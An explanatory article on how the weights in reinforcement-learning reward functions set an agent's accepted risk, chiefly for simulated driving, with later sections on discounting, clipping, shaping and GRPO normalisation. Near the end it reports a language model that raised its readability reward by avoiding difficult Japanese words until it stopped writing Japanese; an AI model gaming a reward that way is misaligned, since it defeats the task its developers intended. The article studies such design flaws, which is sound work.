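# How reward weights set an AI agent's risk tolerance, and how people could choose it openly

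## Rewards, weights and what risk tolerance means

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, or agent, acts in some environment, receives a numerical score at each step, and adjusts its behaviour to raise its total score. People write the rule that produces the scores, which is called the reward function. For most practical tasks, this rule adds up several terms because several things matter at once. A self-driving car, for example, should make progress, waste little time and hit nothing. Each term has a weight, and together the weights determine how much risk the agent will take for a given benefit, even if whoever chose them never had a level of risk in mind.

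Suppose a car's reward function gives 1 point per kilometre of progress, deducts 0.5 points per minute and deducts 100 points per collision. Someone had to choose the 100, because neither the road nor the learning algorithm supplies it, and the code would run just as well with 50 or 5,000. With a deduction of 0.5 points per minute, choosing 100 makes one collision count the same as 200 minutes of delay.

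Real driving rewards have the same structure. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained simulated cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with 0.25 points for each waypoint reached and a collision penalty of C × (1 + 0.1v), where v is the car's speed in metres per second. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) set 25 points for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, though their agent also trains under a separate limit on risk, so its safety does not depend on these numbers alone. The planner in *Driving is a Game* (2025) has a collision cost of −1.5 and a progress weight of 0.9, both listed as hyperparameters, the settings that designers pick by hand. Designers usually try different numbers until the car drives acceptably. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox,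 Allievi and colleagues (2021) for *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* had done this.

The Tartu experiment also shows that the collision number changes behaviour. To vary the drivers, Sisask and colleagues drew C at random between 0 and 1 for each car and gave the value to the car's network as an input. At 10 metres per second, a car with C = 1 loses 2 points in a collision, as much as it can earn from all eight waypoints on the longest route. A car with C = 0.1 loses 0.2 points, less than the value of a single waypoint. A tenth of the cars had C below 0.1, so about 19% of randomly chosen pairs would include at least one of them, but they were involved in 49% of collisions. Both cars would have C below 0.1 in 1% of random pairs, but both did in 8% of collisions.

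Weights matter most where the agent can gain something by risking a harm, and changing them does not always have a visible effect. The same cars also had a randomly drawn penalty for hitting the edge of the road, but raising it above about 0.25 made no further difference. Sisask and colleagues suspect this is because there is little to gain by hitting the edge. Varying the weights in *Driving is a Game* also changed its benchmark scores only slightly.

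### The weighted sum

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each situation. Following a policy produces a *trajectory*, one course of events from start to finish. The *return* of a trajectory is its total reward. Because traffic and chance events vary between drives, one policy can produce many trajectories. Its *expected return* is the average return over all of them, with each trajectory counted in proportion to its probability. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return.

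At each step, a reward function of the common kind computes

$$R = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n$$

where each $f$ measures something (kilometres covered, minutes elapsed, collisions) and each $w$ is its weight. The weights also do the work of converting units. Minutes and collisions have no common measure until somebody multiplies each by a number, and Knox and colleagues suggest that designers fall back on trial and error partly because they have no principled way to do this.

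If $F_i$ stands for the total of $f_i$ over a trajectory, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the expected return of a policy is

$$J = w_1 E[F_1] + w_2 E[F_2] + \dots + w_n E[F_n]$$

where $E$ means "the average of". Only averages appear in this formula. Two policies with the same average distance, average time and average number of collisions get the same score, however differently their good and bad days are distributed.

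### Accepted risk and risk attitude

People use "risk tolerance" for two different things, and a reward function can be sensible about one and badly wrong about the other.

*Accepted risk* is the highest probability of a harm at which acting still has a higher expected return than not acting. Suppose the car with the 1, 0.5 and 100 point weights is on a 10-kilometre trip and comes up behind a slow lorry. It can overtake or wait, and waiting adds two minutes to the trip. To keep the sums simple, assume a collision is a scrape that does not end the trip.

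| Course of events | Kilometres | Minutes | Collisions | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the lorry | 10 | 14 | 0 | 3 |
| Overtake safely | 10 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Overtake and collide | 10 | 12 | 1 | −96 |

If overtaking leads to a collision with probability p, its expected return is 4 − 100p. This beats the 3 points for waiting when p is below 1 in 100, so the agent will accept a collision risk of up to 1 in 100 to save two minutes. With a collision weight of −10,000, the limit would be 1 in 10,000. In both cases the agent is maximising its average return rather than seeking danger, and the sizes of the weights determine how much risk it accepts.

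*Risk attitude* is how the spread of outcomes affects an evaluation when their average stays the same. Suppose one route always takes 20 minutes, and another takes either 10 or 30 minutes with equal chance. An agent that loses 0.5 points per minute loses 10 points on average on either route, so it has no reason to prefer one and is risk-neutral. A passenger with a train to catch in 25 minutes would strongly prefer the first route, because the second has a 50% chance of making them miss it.

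A designer can build some aversion to spread into a reward term by making it nonlinear. If the time penalty is the square of the minutes divided by 40, it is still 10 points for the steady route but averages 12.5 for the variable one (2.5 on a good day, 22.5 on a bad one). The agent is now averse to spread in minutes but still neutral about spread in the return, because it maximises the average return. To change that, the designer would have to replace the average with another measure, such as conditional value at risk, which is the average outcome within a stated worst fraction of cases.

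The two properties interact. With the bent time penalty, cutting a trip from 14 minutes to 12 is worth 1.3 points instead of 1, so the collision risk the agent accepts when overtaking rises from 1% to 1.3%. They are still different properties, and it is misleading to call a reward function "risk-averse" just because it has a large collision penalty. An agent with a collision weight of −10,000 accepts a hundredth of the collision risk when overtaking that an agent with a weight of −100 does, but both are equally indifferent to spread.

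### Lotteries and expected utility

Decision theorists would call the overtaking decision a lottery, meaning a choice whose possible outcomes have stated probabilities. The standard account of how to choose among lotteries is expected utility theory, which assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, and ranks lotteries by their average utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns how to pursue whatever ends one has.

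In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person's preferences fit this pattern if, and only if, they obey four axioms. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) restates these axioms for reinforcement learning. One axiom, completeness, requires a person to prefer one lottery or be indifferent when comparing any two. Another, transitivity, requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C.

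Any calculation of accepted risk depends on the continuity axiom. Suppose a person would rather arrive on time than two minutes late, and would rather arrive late than collide. If they could choose a lottery between arriving on time and colliding, they would prefer it to being late when the chance of collision is zero, but not when it is 100%. Under the continuity axiom, there is some probability in between, called the *indifference point*, at which they have no preference. In the lorry example, the reward function sets this point at a 1% chance of collision. Someone who believes that no saving of time could justify any chance of a death, however tiny, rejects continuity. That view is coherent, but it is hard to reconcile with driving to the shops, which carries a small risk of killing someone.

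Independence is the requirement that a preference between two options stay the same when both are mixed with the same third possibility. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, if you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate. Chocolate is equally likely either way, so it should not affect the decision.

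People do break this rule. The best-known case comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. Many people would take a certain $1 million over a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In each problem, both options share an 89% chance of the same outcome, which is $1 million in the first problem and nothing in the second. The problems are otherwise identical, so independence requires anyone who takes the certain $1 million to also prefer the 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function reproduces this pattern. People seem to value the certainty of the first option in its own right, which an average of utilities doesn't capture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts risk aversion among four major challenges to the claim that expected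 utility theory covers all rational preferences.

### Why the numbers mean more than a ranking

Training ranks policies by their average return, and each policy is in effect a lottery over trajectories, so the return plays the same role as utility in expected utility theory. The return must therefore measure how much better one outcome is than another, because averaging utilities makes sense only if they measure this (Quiggin 2002, *Expected utility*).

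A designer can easily change an agent's risk tolerance without noticing. Suppose the designer changes the collision weight from −100 to −10. Overtaking safely still earns 4, waiting still earns 3, and overtaking with a collision now earns −6. The highest collision risk the agent will accept to overtake rises from 1% to 10%, but the order of the three outcomes is unchanged, so anyone checking whether the reward function ranks good drives above bad ones would find nothing wrong.

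Von Neumann and Morgenstern start from a person's preferences and derive numbers from them. A reward designer usually starts with the numbers, and so commits the agent to preferences among lotteries that perhaps nobody holds. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to the expressions of a language. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences that the whole reward function represents.

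It follows that some changes to the numbers are empty. Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant changes no choice. In the lorry example, multiplying by ten gives returns of 40, 30 and −960, and the accepted risk is still (40 − 30) / (40 + 960), or 1%. Adding the same constant to every return changes nothing either, since the constant drops out of both differences. Only ratios of differences in return matter. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, put this geometrically: if the weights are a vector, only its direction counts, so a reward function with n weights involves n − 1 real choices. (All this concerns which policy is best. A particular training algorithm may still run better or worse on large numbers.)

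So nobody can judge a collision penalty by its size alone. Li and Okhrin deduct 10 points for hitting a vehicle, which is two fifths of their reward for arriving. A Tartu car with C = 1 loses only 2 points for a collision at 10 metres per second, but those 2 points equal all the waypoint rewards on the longest route.

Adding a constant to every *step*, unlike adding one to every complete return, can change what the agent chooses, because trajectories differ in length. If the car gets an extra point per minute, waiting behind the lorry earns 3 + 14 = 17 and overtaking safely earns 4 + 12 = 16. The car would then wait even if overtaking carried no risk.

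### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed that a single reward function can express everything people might want from an agent. His *reward hypothesis* says that having a goal comes down to maximising the expected total of one number received over time. Bowling and colleagues proved exactly when this holds for rewards that depend only on the latest step. The preferences must satisfy the four axioms and a fifth, "temporal γ-indifference", under which putting the same step in front of two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) had already shown in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that a plain sum of rewards requires a condition beyond the original four.

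Some ordinary-sounding goals fail these conditions. "Go as fast as possible while keeping expected harm under a ceiling" can violate both independence and continuity, because mixing a forbidden plan with a safe option can bring expected harm under the ceiling and so reverse a preference. Bowling and colleagues conclude that such goals do not always fit their definition of a goal. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) uses the same mathematics to argue that the reward hypothesis fails, because living things have needs that work as minimum requirements. The two papers disagree about whether anyone who wants a ceiling on harm must accept the axioms, and the theorem cannot settle this.

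## Calculating the risk a reward function accepts

The lorry example compared two ways of finishing a trip, and Knox and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to whether to make the trip at all. Their test needs the returns of three trajectories: a drive that reaches its destination, a drive that goes well until it crashes halfway, and a car that stays parked. Anyone with the reward function and a few facts about the task can estimate these returns by hand, without training an agent.

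### The formula

Call the three returns $G_{success}$, $G_{crash}$ and $G_{idle}$. If a drive ends in a crash with probability p, its expected return is $(1-p)G_{success} + pG_{crash}$. At the indifference point this equals $G_{idle}$, and solving for p gives

$$p = \frac{G_{success} - G_{idle}}{G_{success} - G_{crash}}$$

The numerator is the reward for a successful drive minus the reward for staying parked, and the denominator is the reward for a successful drive minus the reward for a crash. The result, p, is the accepted risk of crashing when the car sets out.

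With the weights from the lorry example, a 10-kilometre trip in 12 minutes earns 4 points and staying parked earns 0. If a crash now ends the trip, crashing halfway earns 5 − 3 − 100 = −98. The accepted risk is therefore 4/102, or 3.9%. With the same weights, the accepted risk for overtaking the lorry was only 1%, because overtaking gained one point instead of four. A reward function has a separate accepted risk for each choice, so a single figure only makes sense if the choice is stated.

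A probability per trip is hard to compare between long and short trips, so Knox and colleagues convert it to a distance. At the indifference point there are (1 − p)/p successful trips for every crash, and the trip that crashes covers half the route. With a route of length L,

$$\text{km per collision} = L\left(\frac{1-p}{p} + \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

For the 10-kilometre trip, that is 24.5 successful trips plus half a trip, or 250 kilometres per collision. A higher figure means a stricter reward function.

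The formula also shows when a reward function ranks the outcomes in the wrong order. A p above 1 means that even a certain crash scores better than parking, and a negative p means that parking scores better than a drive that is sure to succeed. But as with the lorry, the right order doesn't guarantee a sensible p. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives a lecture example with returns of 10 for success, 0 for idling and −50 for a crash, which makes the accepted risk 10/60, or one crash in six.

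### A left turn across two lanes

One published reward function closely resembles that lecture example. In *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated car to cross junctions without traffic lights. The car earned 1 point for getting across and lost 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every 0.2-second time step. Each attempt lasted at most 20 seconds.

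For a left turn across two lanes, Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and covers about 20 metres, or six lane widths. The three returns are then:

| Course of events | Time steps | Cost of time | Final reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross safely | 20 | −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Wait until time runs out | 100 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Crash halfway across | 10 | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |

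The accepted crash probability is (0.8 + 1)/(0.8 + 10.1) = 1.8/10.9, or 16.5%. This means about five successful crossings per crash, or 0.11 kilometres per collision at 20 metres per crossing. The collision penalty may look cautious because it is ten times the reward for success.

A designer can also use the formula to calculate the penalty for a chosen level of risk. For the car to accept a risk of one crash in a million attempts, the gap between success and a crash has to be a million times the 1.8-point gap between success and waiting. Since the reward for getting across is 1, the collision penalty would have to be about 1.8 million. Few people would reach that number by trying values until the car drives well.

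### The survey

Knox and colleagues ran the test on published research. They gathered 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find in the leading robotics and machine learning venues, and picked 10 to examine closely. Only one of the 10 fully described its reward function, discount factor, time steps and rules for ending a drive, so the team wrote to the researchers for the missing details. They could run the test on nine of the papers, but not on the tenth, where a collision appears to have been impossible.

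Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher return to a car that crashes halfway along its route than to one that stays parked. This is usually because the car receives points for speed or progress many times a second but receives the collision penalty only once. Under a reward function that Chen and colleagues published in 2019, a car travelling at 5 metres per second earns 49 points every second. It loses 11 points for crashing and leaving the lane, less than it earns in a quarter of a second. A car that crashes halfway along a 125-metre route therefore finishes with 601.5 points, compared with −50 for a car that sits still for the 50 seconds allowed.

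The test places the crash at the halfway mark, but this makes little difference in such cases. Under a 2018 reward function by Liang and colleagues, a car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour earns 600 points a second. Knox and colleagues calculate a penalty of 1,100 points for hitting another vehicle after a second in the wrong lane. The car can earn that back in under two seconds. One of the seven should be exempt because its task was a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say that nobody should hold it to the standards of a real road.

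The two remaining reward functions, from Isele and colleagues and from LeTS-Drive, put the three outcomes in the right order. To judge how much risk they accept, Knox and colleagues compared them with human drivers. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries and Deaths* (2017) found that American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash more often per mile than any other age group. Knox and colleagues multiplied that group's crash rate by 37, an estimate of the effect of a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or more, to get a rough rate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old. They reasoned that American society lets sober teenagers drive but forbids anyone to drive drunk, so the risk it tolerates probably lies between those two crash rates.

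None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than the drunk teenager's. The strictest, LeTS-Drive, had an indifference point of about 1 kilometre per collision, which is 2,000 times the drunk teenager's crash rate. The implied distances per collision are roughly 2,000 kilometres for the drunk teenager and 75,000 for the sober one. Even the penalty of 1.8 million falls between them, because one crash in a million attempts of 20 metres each is one per 20,000 kilometres.

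The comparison is rough, because the human figures count police-recorded collisions on all kinds of road, while the reward functions penalise any contact on a short, difficult stretch. Driving 20 metres through a junction is also far more dangerous than driving 20 metres elsewhere. But these differences don't explain the whole gap. If a car met one such left turn per kilometre and could never crash anywhere else, Isele and colleagues' reward function would still accept about one collision every 6 kilometres, which is more than 300 times the drunk teenager's rate.

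### Recomputing LeTS-Drive

In *LeTS-Drive*, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2019) steered a simulated car through dense crowds by searching over possible futures. Their reward function contains only penalties. The car loses 0.1 for each time step and another 0.1 whenever it speeds up or slows down, and it earns 0 for reaching the goal. The penalty for hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the car's speed in metres per second.

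Knox and colleagues took the average results of the full system, 29.6 seconds and 18.2 decelerations per drive, and assumed a 40-metre route because the maps are 40 metres square. With ten steps a second, a successful drive returns −29.6 − 1.82 = −31.42. A car that stays still for 120 seconds returns −120.

Their crash return is wrong in both the preprint and Knox and colleagues' 2023 journal version, which print it as −515.71. Half a drive contributes −15.71, and the remaining −500 is the penalty for a crash at zero speed. But they assume that the car crashes at its average speed of 40/29.6 = 1.35 metres per second, which makes the penalty about 2,326 and the return about −2,342. This corrected return gives the published results of a 96.17% chance of success at the indifference point, hence a 3.8% accepted risk of crashing, and 1.02 kilometres per collision. The error therefore doesn't affect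 the conclusion, but a reader who starts from the printed −515.71 will get an accepted risk of 18%.

The slip is useful in one way, because it shows how much depends on the assumed speed. Holding everything else fixed and changing only the speed at impact gives:

| Speed at impact (m/s) | Crash return | Accepted crash risk | Km per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −516 | 18.3% | 0.2 |
| 1.35 | −2,342 | 3.8% | 1.0 |
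| 3 | −9,516 | 0.93% | 4.3 |
| 10 | −100,516 | 0.09% | 45 |

The result also depends on the assumed route length. Doubling the route to 80 metres in the same time also doubles the speed, and the result rises from 1 kilometre per collision to about 7. Isele and colleagues' reward function ignores speed, so doubling the route would only double the kilometres per collision and leave the 16.5% unchanged. Knox and colleagues invite readers to vary their assumptions and expect the qualitative results to hold. They seem to be right about speed and route length, since even 45 kilometres per collision is far below 2,000.

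### What counts as not driving

The choice of baseline is a more serious weakness. Both of the reward functions that rank the outcomes correctly penalize a parked car for the time it waits, so its return depends on how long it is assumed to wait. For another of the nine reward functions, written for a highway task in which stopping would be dangerous, Knox and colleagues instead assumed that the car could score 0 by not setting out.

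If declining scores 0 everywhere, Isele and colleagues' accepted risk drops from 16.5% to 0.8/10.9, or 7.3%. LeTS-Drive's successful drives return −31.42, so staying at home always scores higher, however safe the driving. The claim that none of the nine requires safer driving than a drunk teenager's therefore holds for LeTS-Drive only if its car is already among the pedestrians and time is counting against it. That condition fits Cai and colleagues' planner, which was built to get a car across a crowded junction, not to decide whether the journey was worthwhile. But the figure of "1 kilometre per collision" depends on both the reward function and a two-minute wait.

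Comparing two policies that someone might use avoids this problem. Isele and colleagues ran a second set of trials in which large objects blocked the car's view, traffic was heavier, other cars never braked and the time limit was 60 seconds. A hand-written rule that crept forward and waited for a clear gap never crashed, but with the shortest obstructions it ran out of time in 16% of attempts. A trained agent that could also creep forward got across in 93% of attempts and crashed in 7%. Based on their average crossing times, and again assuming that crashes happen halfway through a crossing, the average return is about −0.35 for the trained agent and −0.84 for the rule. The reward function therefore ranks a car that crashes about once in 14 attempts above one that never crashes, even though Isele and colleagues call a collision rate of zero "very important".

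### Accepted risk is not a forecast

A car whose reward function accepts a 16.5% chance of crashing may crash far less often than that. In the left turn across two lanes with a clear view, Isele and colleagues' best agent crashed in 0.01% of its trials. LeTS-Drive crashed in 0.2% of about 1,000 drives, although its reward function accepted a 3.8% chance.

This is because an agent can usually wait a moment for a better gap, so it rarely has to choose between driving dangerously and not driving. In Isele and colleagues' task, the agent loses 0.05 points for each extra second of waiting, so it should accept an additional crash risk of at most 0.05/10.9, about 0.5%, to save that second. When traffic is light and the view is clear, it can keep the added risk much lower while losing almost no reward.

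The reward function's permissiveness becomes visible when the agent lacks safe options. In the trials with blocked views, an agent that could choose only when to go crashed in 28% to 37% of attempts. An agent with the same reward function that could also creep forward for a look crashed in 4% to 7%. A low crash rate in testing may therefore reflect how easy the test was more than how much danger the reward function accepts, which is a reason to calculate the threshold separately.

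### Newer reward functions

The 10 papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely date from 2017 to 2020. The field has changed since then, but some of the same weaknesses remain. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that a reward function that penalizes only collisions gives a drive full of near misses the same score as a safer drive. It adds that the industry's safety standards don't define safety in a way that a designer could turn into a reward function.

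In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) try to fix such faults. They warn that the penalties for a long wait can add up to more than the penalty for hitting the obstacle that blocks the road. Their own reward function has no penalty for running out of time and adds one that grows as the car gets dangerously close to others. In simulated junctions, it cut collisions by 21% on average compared with earlier reward functions. But the car can still gain up to 1 point per step for progress, while a collision subtracts between half and all of a weight that the team tuned by experiment. Whether crashing halfway scores worse than staying parked depends largely on how that weight compares with the points the car collects before the crash.

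The recent reward functions described earlier give similar results when only their main terms count and parking scores 0. With Li and Okhrin's 25 points for arriving and −10 for hitting a vehicle, an agent would accept a crash risk of up to 25/35, or 71%, so safe driving depends heavily on their separate limit on risk. A Tartu car with C = 1, on the longest route and at 10 metres per second, would accept up to 67%. With C below 0.5, it would score higher by crashing halfway than by staying put, though Sisask and colleagues included careless drivers on purpose. These calculations leave out the other reward terms, so they justify running the full test on newer work but can't replace it.

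### Would a large penalty stop the car from learning?

Designers have a practical reason to keep collision penalties small. An untrained agent crashes constantly, and if the penalty is large enough, the first thing the agent learns is not to move.

In the left-turn example, an agent that crashes in half its attempts averages −4.65 points, and one that waits out the clock gets −1. So even with a penalty of 10, staying still is the better policy until the agent crashes less than 16.5% of the time. If the penalty were 1.8 million, an agent that had improved to one crash in 1,000 attempts would still average about −1,800 and do better by waiting. Waiting would be the correct choice at its current skill, but an agent that has stopped moving also stops gathering the experience it needs to improve. Abouelazm and colleagues similarly warn that an agent may settle on never moving if progress has too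 little weight.

Very low crash rates are also hard to measure. Isele and colleagues trained their best agent on 250,000 simulated crossings per scenario. At one crash per million crossings, that training would produce an average of 0.25 crashes per scenario, so the agent would have almost no data from which to learn whether it was safe enough.

Knox and colleagues reply that this objection confuses the task with the method of teaching it. A learner that drives badly needs a lenient collision penalty to keep it moving, and the penalty has to become stricter as its driving improves, but the harm a collision does to people stays the same. They propose to fix the true reward function at a risk tolerance that people would want on real roads, and to add a temporary adjustment that lowers the collision penalty at the start of training. The effective penalty then rises to its true value as the adjustment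 shrinks to zero. Starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well would also help.

This answers the objection in principle, because a beginner's need for a lenient penalty doesn't justify keeping that penalty at the end of training. It is less clear that this works in practice. If the penalty grows faster than the agent's skill, parking becomes the best policy again, and the agent gets stuck at a later stage. Knox and colleagues leave learning from a reward function that passes their tests to future work. In a lecture, Knox lists gradually removing training rewards among the recognised safe methods, but notes that researchers still disagree about whether such methods are desirable.

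Training software may also shrink a very large penalty. Knox warns about clipping, a common technique that keeps learning stable by limiting every reward to a fixed range, often −1 to 1. Clipping would leave the 1 point for crossing the junction unchanged but reduce the penalty of 1.8 million to 1. The crash return would then be −1.1, and a reward function written to accept one crash in a million would accept a crash risk of 1.8/1.9, or about 95%.

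## How time penalties, discounting and tuning change the accepted risk

A designer can double or triple the accepted risk without changing the collision penalty, just by adjusting settings that seem unrelated to safety, such as the time limit on each attempt.

### Time penalties and time limits

Without its time penalty, Isele and colleagues' left turn would give 1 point for crossing, −10 for a crash and 0 for waiting, so the accepted risk would be 1/11, or 9.1%. The penalty of 0.01 per 0.2-second step changes all three returns:

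| Time penalty | Time limit | Cross in 4 seconds | Wait | Crash halfway | Accepted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 1 | 0 | −10 | 9.1% |
| 0.01 per step | 20 seconds | 0.8 | −1 | −10.1 | 16.5% |
| 0.01 per step | 60 seconds | 0.8 | −3 | −10.1 | 34.9% |

Almost all of the increase comes from the penalty for waiting. A successful crossing loses only 0.2 points to the time penalty, while a car that waits loses 1 point over 20 seconds and 3 points over 60. Each second added to the time limit raises the accepted risk by about half a percentage point. With a limit of 202 seconds, waiting would score −10.1, the same as crashing, so the accepted risk would be 100%.

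Isele and colleagues used the 60-second limit in the trials with blocked views, where crossing probably takes longer than 4 seconds. A longer crossing changes the accepted risk only slightly; it would still be 33% if crossing took 10 seconds.

Knox and colleagues suspect that most of the time limits in their survey were there to make training feasible, not as part of the task, and that the algorithms correctly didn't treat running out of time as the end of the task. If so, a waiting car faces an endless series of small penalties, and their total depends on discounting.

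### Discounting

Most learning algorithms give later rewards less weight than earlier ones. They multiply a reward t steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. If γ is 0.99, a harm 500 steps away counts for $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%, of its stated weight.

Driving simulations often use ten steps per second, so 500 steps last 50 seconds. Knox recommends calculating how long a reward takes to lose 99% of its value. At ten steps per second, this takes 4.4 seconds with a discount factor of 0.9, 45.8 seconds with 0.99 and nearly 8 minutes with 0.999. Liang and colleagues used 0.9, so a collision five seconds ahead hardly counted.

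Discounting raises the accepted risk when the benefit comes before the harm. Suppose a car gains 1 point immediately for turning onto a faster road. Fifty seconds later, the road reaches a dangerous junction, where a collision loses 100 points. Without discounting, the car should accept up to a 1% chance of that collision. With a discount factor of 0.99 applied every tenth of a second, the 100 points count as only 0.66, so the car would take the road even if the collision were certain. If the benefit and the harm arrived together, discounting would shrink both equally and the accepted risk would stay at 1%.

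Discounting can also have the opposite effect. Isele and colleagues also used a discount factor of 0.99. If it applies at every 0.2-second step, the penalties for waiting forever total only 1 point. The accepted risk is then 12.9% with the 20-second limit, 16.2% with the 60-second limit and 16.6% with no limit, so the time limit matters much less than in the table.

Knox and colleagues leave discounting out of their calculations because designers normally use it to keep learning stable, not to describe what they want. Knox advises against discounting when defining any task that has an end. But Isele and colleagues' agent learned from discounted rewards, so the discounted figure of 12.9% is probably a better estimate of the risk it was learning to accept than the undiscounted 16.5%.

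### What a collision ends

A collision that ends the drive also ends the rewards and penalties the car would have received afterwards. It therefore lowers the car's total reward by the stated penalty plus the value of the rest of the drive, which can be positive or negative.

Knox and colleagues examined a 2020 reward function by Toromanoff and colleagues that gave a car up to 1 point per step for driving well and took away 1 point when the drive ended. Training drives continued until something went wrong, so with a discount factor of 0.99, a car that drove perfectly could expect up to 100 points of discounted future reward. A collision could therefore reduce its total reward by about 100 times the stated penalty. If the car would have left its route ten steps later anyway, the same collision would reduce the total by only about 10 points.

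If the rest of the drive would bring only penalties, ending it early avoids them. In the left turn with a 60-second limit, a car that would otherwise wait until time runs out can avoid almost 3 points of time penalties by crashing at the start, which reduces the effective collision penalty from 10 to about 7.

Work on Atari games, long a standard test for these algorithms, relied on the same effect. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a common rule that ends the episode whenever the agent loses a life, even though the game continues. An agent that loses a life therefore misses all the points it might have scored later, even if the game deducts nothing.

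### Extra, duplicated and missing terms

Designers often add rewards for behaviour they expect to help, such as staying in the centre of the lane. This practice, called reward shaping, can speed up learning, but the extra terms also affect how much risk the agent accepts. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed. They examined eight of those 13 closely, and none separated the shaping terms from the true reward.

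Min and colleagues' 2019 reward function for highway driving, for example, deducts 0.25 for changing lanes and 10 for a collision. If these were the only two terms, a car would stay behind a hazard unless changing lanes cut its collision risk by more than 2.5 percentage points. A collision also forfeits future reward, which would lower this threshold. Without the lane-change penalty, the car would change lanes for any reduction in risk.

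Some kinds of shaping avoid this problem. The best known, which Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999, assigns a number to each situation and adds each change in that number to the agent's reward. The intermediate values cancel out, so the total added reward depends only on where the agent starts and finishes, and the best policy stays the same.

Duplicated terms are harder to spot. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward function that penalises both collisions and repair costs, which counts damage to the car twice. In the lorry example, a repair term averaging 20 points per collision would reduce the accepted risk from 1% to 0.83%. Counting a benefit twice raises the accepted risk, which would double if a speed bonus made overtaking worth 2 points instead of 1.

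An omitted term has a weight of zero. If the reward function doesn't include passengers' comfort, the agent will accept guaranteed discomfort for any gain, however small.

### Clipping

Reward clipping, which cut a collision penalty from 1.8 million to 1 in the earlier example, was standard in Atari research. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that if every reward in a game is larger than 1, an agent trained on clipped rewards learns to score as often as possible and ignores how much each score is worth.

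*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) introduced Pop-Art, a way to keep learning stable without losing this information. Pop-Art rescales the network's learning targets during training and adjusts the output layer to compensate. Across 57 Atari games, it did about as well overall without clipping as agents did with clipped rewards. It did worse on some games because the true rewards gave the agent a different problem to solve.

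### Normalising rewards in language-model training

Language models that learn from several rewards at once have a similar problem. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write a group of answers to the same prompt. GRPO adds up each answer's rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer.

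Dividing by the spread limits the effect of a large penalty. *TAP* (2026) shows that if one answer in a group of G breaks a rule and the penalty is large enough to dominate the spread, that answer's advantage is about $-\sqrt{G-1}$. In a group of 16 this is −3.87, whether the penalty is a thousand or a million. The penalty does not affect groups in which no answer breaks the rule.

For example, suppose a risky way of answering scores slightly more than a safe way, and each group contains eight answers of each kind. If no risky answer breaks the rule, each has an advantage of +1, for a total of +8. If one breaks it and incurs a huge penalty, that answer gets −3.87 and the other seven risky answers get +0.26 each, for a total of about −2.1. A group with no violations pushes the model towards risk almost four times as hard as a group with one violation pushes it away. Allowing for groups with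 several violations, training favours the risky way until about 16% of risky answers break the rule, however large the penalty is. By comparison, if the risky way gained 1 point and a violation lost 1,000, maximising the plain average would favour the risky way only up to a violation rate of 0.1%.

The division doesn't always encourage risk. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the division gives extra weight to prompts where the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. By the paper's formula, raising the success rate from 98% to 99% counts about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%.

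When a model is trained on several rewards, the one that varies most tends to dominate training. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, trained models to translate English into Japanese with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Readability scores varied more, and one model learned to raise them by avoiding difficult Japanese words until it stopped writing Japanese. A small shaping reward can also dominate if every attempt at a task fails. It may then be the only difference between the attempts, and normalisation, which divides by the spread, enlarges it to full size. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) identifies this as one way normalisation can undo the guarantee that safe shaping is supposed to provide.

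One remedy is to normalise each reward separately before adding them up, as Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) do in *GDPO*. This stops a reward from dominating just because its numbers are large, but it also erases any weight that a designer has written into the reward, so only weights applied after normalisation still have an effect. For example, if a violation penalty is the only penalty in its reward term, setting it to 10 or to 10,000 gives the same result.

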